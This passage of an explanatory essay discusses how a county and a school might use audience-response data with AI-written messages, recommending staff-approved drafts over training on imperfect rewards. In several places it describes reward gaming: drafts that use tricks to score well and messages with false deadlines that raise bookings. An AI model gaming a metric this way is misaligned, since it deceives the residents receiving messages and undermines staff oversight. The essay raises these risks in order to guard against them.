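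Most of this work is necessary because the model can write messages that nobody has read. The county can avoid this problem by having staff approve 50 messages and using response data only to choose among them, much as the University of Pennsylvania's HIV project selected existing posts for agencies to share. Reading 50 messages at 30 seconds each takes 25 minutes, and several people can discuss the doubtful ones.

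Choosing among a model's drafts instead of training it further doesn't necessarily reduce performance much. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three common training methods with picking the highest-scoring of several drafts. For the same amount of drift from the original model, picking the best draft came close to the highest reward that is mathematically possible, while the trained models fell well short. The disadvantage is that the model has to write several drafts for every text sent. The tests also measured the reward and not the real goal, so picking from hundreds of unread drafts would still favour those that use tricks to score well. Staff need to approve the drafts before the highest-scoring one is chosen.

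Approved messages can still do harm if a system learns whom to send them to. An accurate message about flu deaths may be acceptable to send to the whole county but cruel to send every week to the residents who seem most anxious. Staff should therefore approve the rules for who receives each message, as well as the text.

A tutor can't work entirely from a fixed list, because students ask unexpected questions. But a school can still select worksheets and hints from an approved collection, and for everything else use a tutor that wasn't trained on responses from the school's students.

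### When to use responses only for evaluation

There is no general test for when training on an imperfect reward is safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists identifying the conditions under which it is safe among the field's most important open problems. Even without a general test, it is clear that an organisation shouldn't train on audience response if it can't measure the target outcome separately, if a false statement would raise the metric and readers couldn't check it, if the audience can't easily refuse, or if the harm would be done before anyone saw the results.

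The school's practice scores don't meet several of these criteria. Students have to do the worksheets, and a bad year of algebra is hard to make up. Delayed exam scores are a better measure, but they provide too little information about each worksheet to train on. The school should use both to evaluate worksheets that teachers have written or approved. If practice scores rise while exam scores don't, teachers can check whether the problems are too easy.

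Bookings are closer to the county's goal, but rewarding the model for them also rewards messages with a false deadline, which most residents can't check. The county can use bookings to compare approved messages and to find neighbourhoods where few people respond. Staff might then learn that residents there can't get to the clinic, and send a mobile clinic instead of another text.
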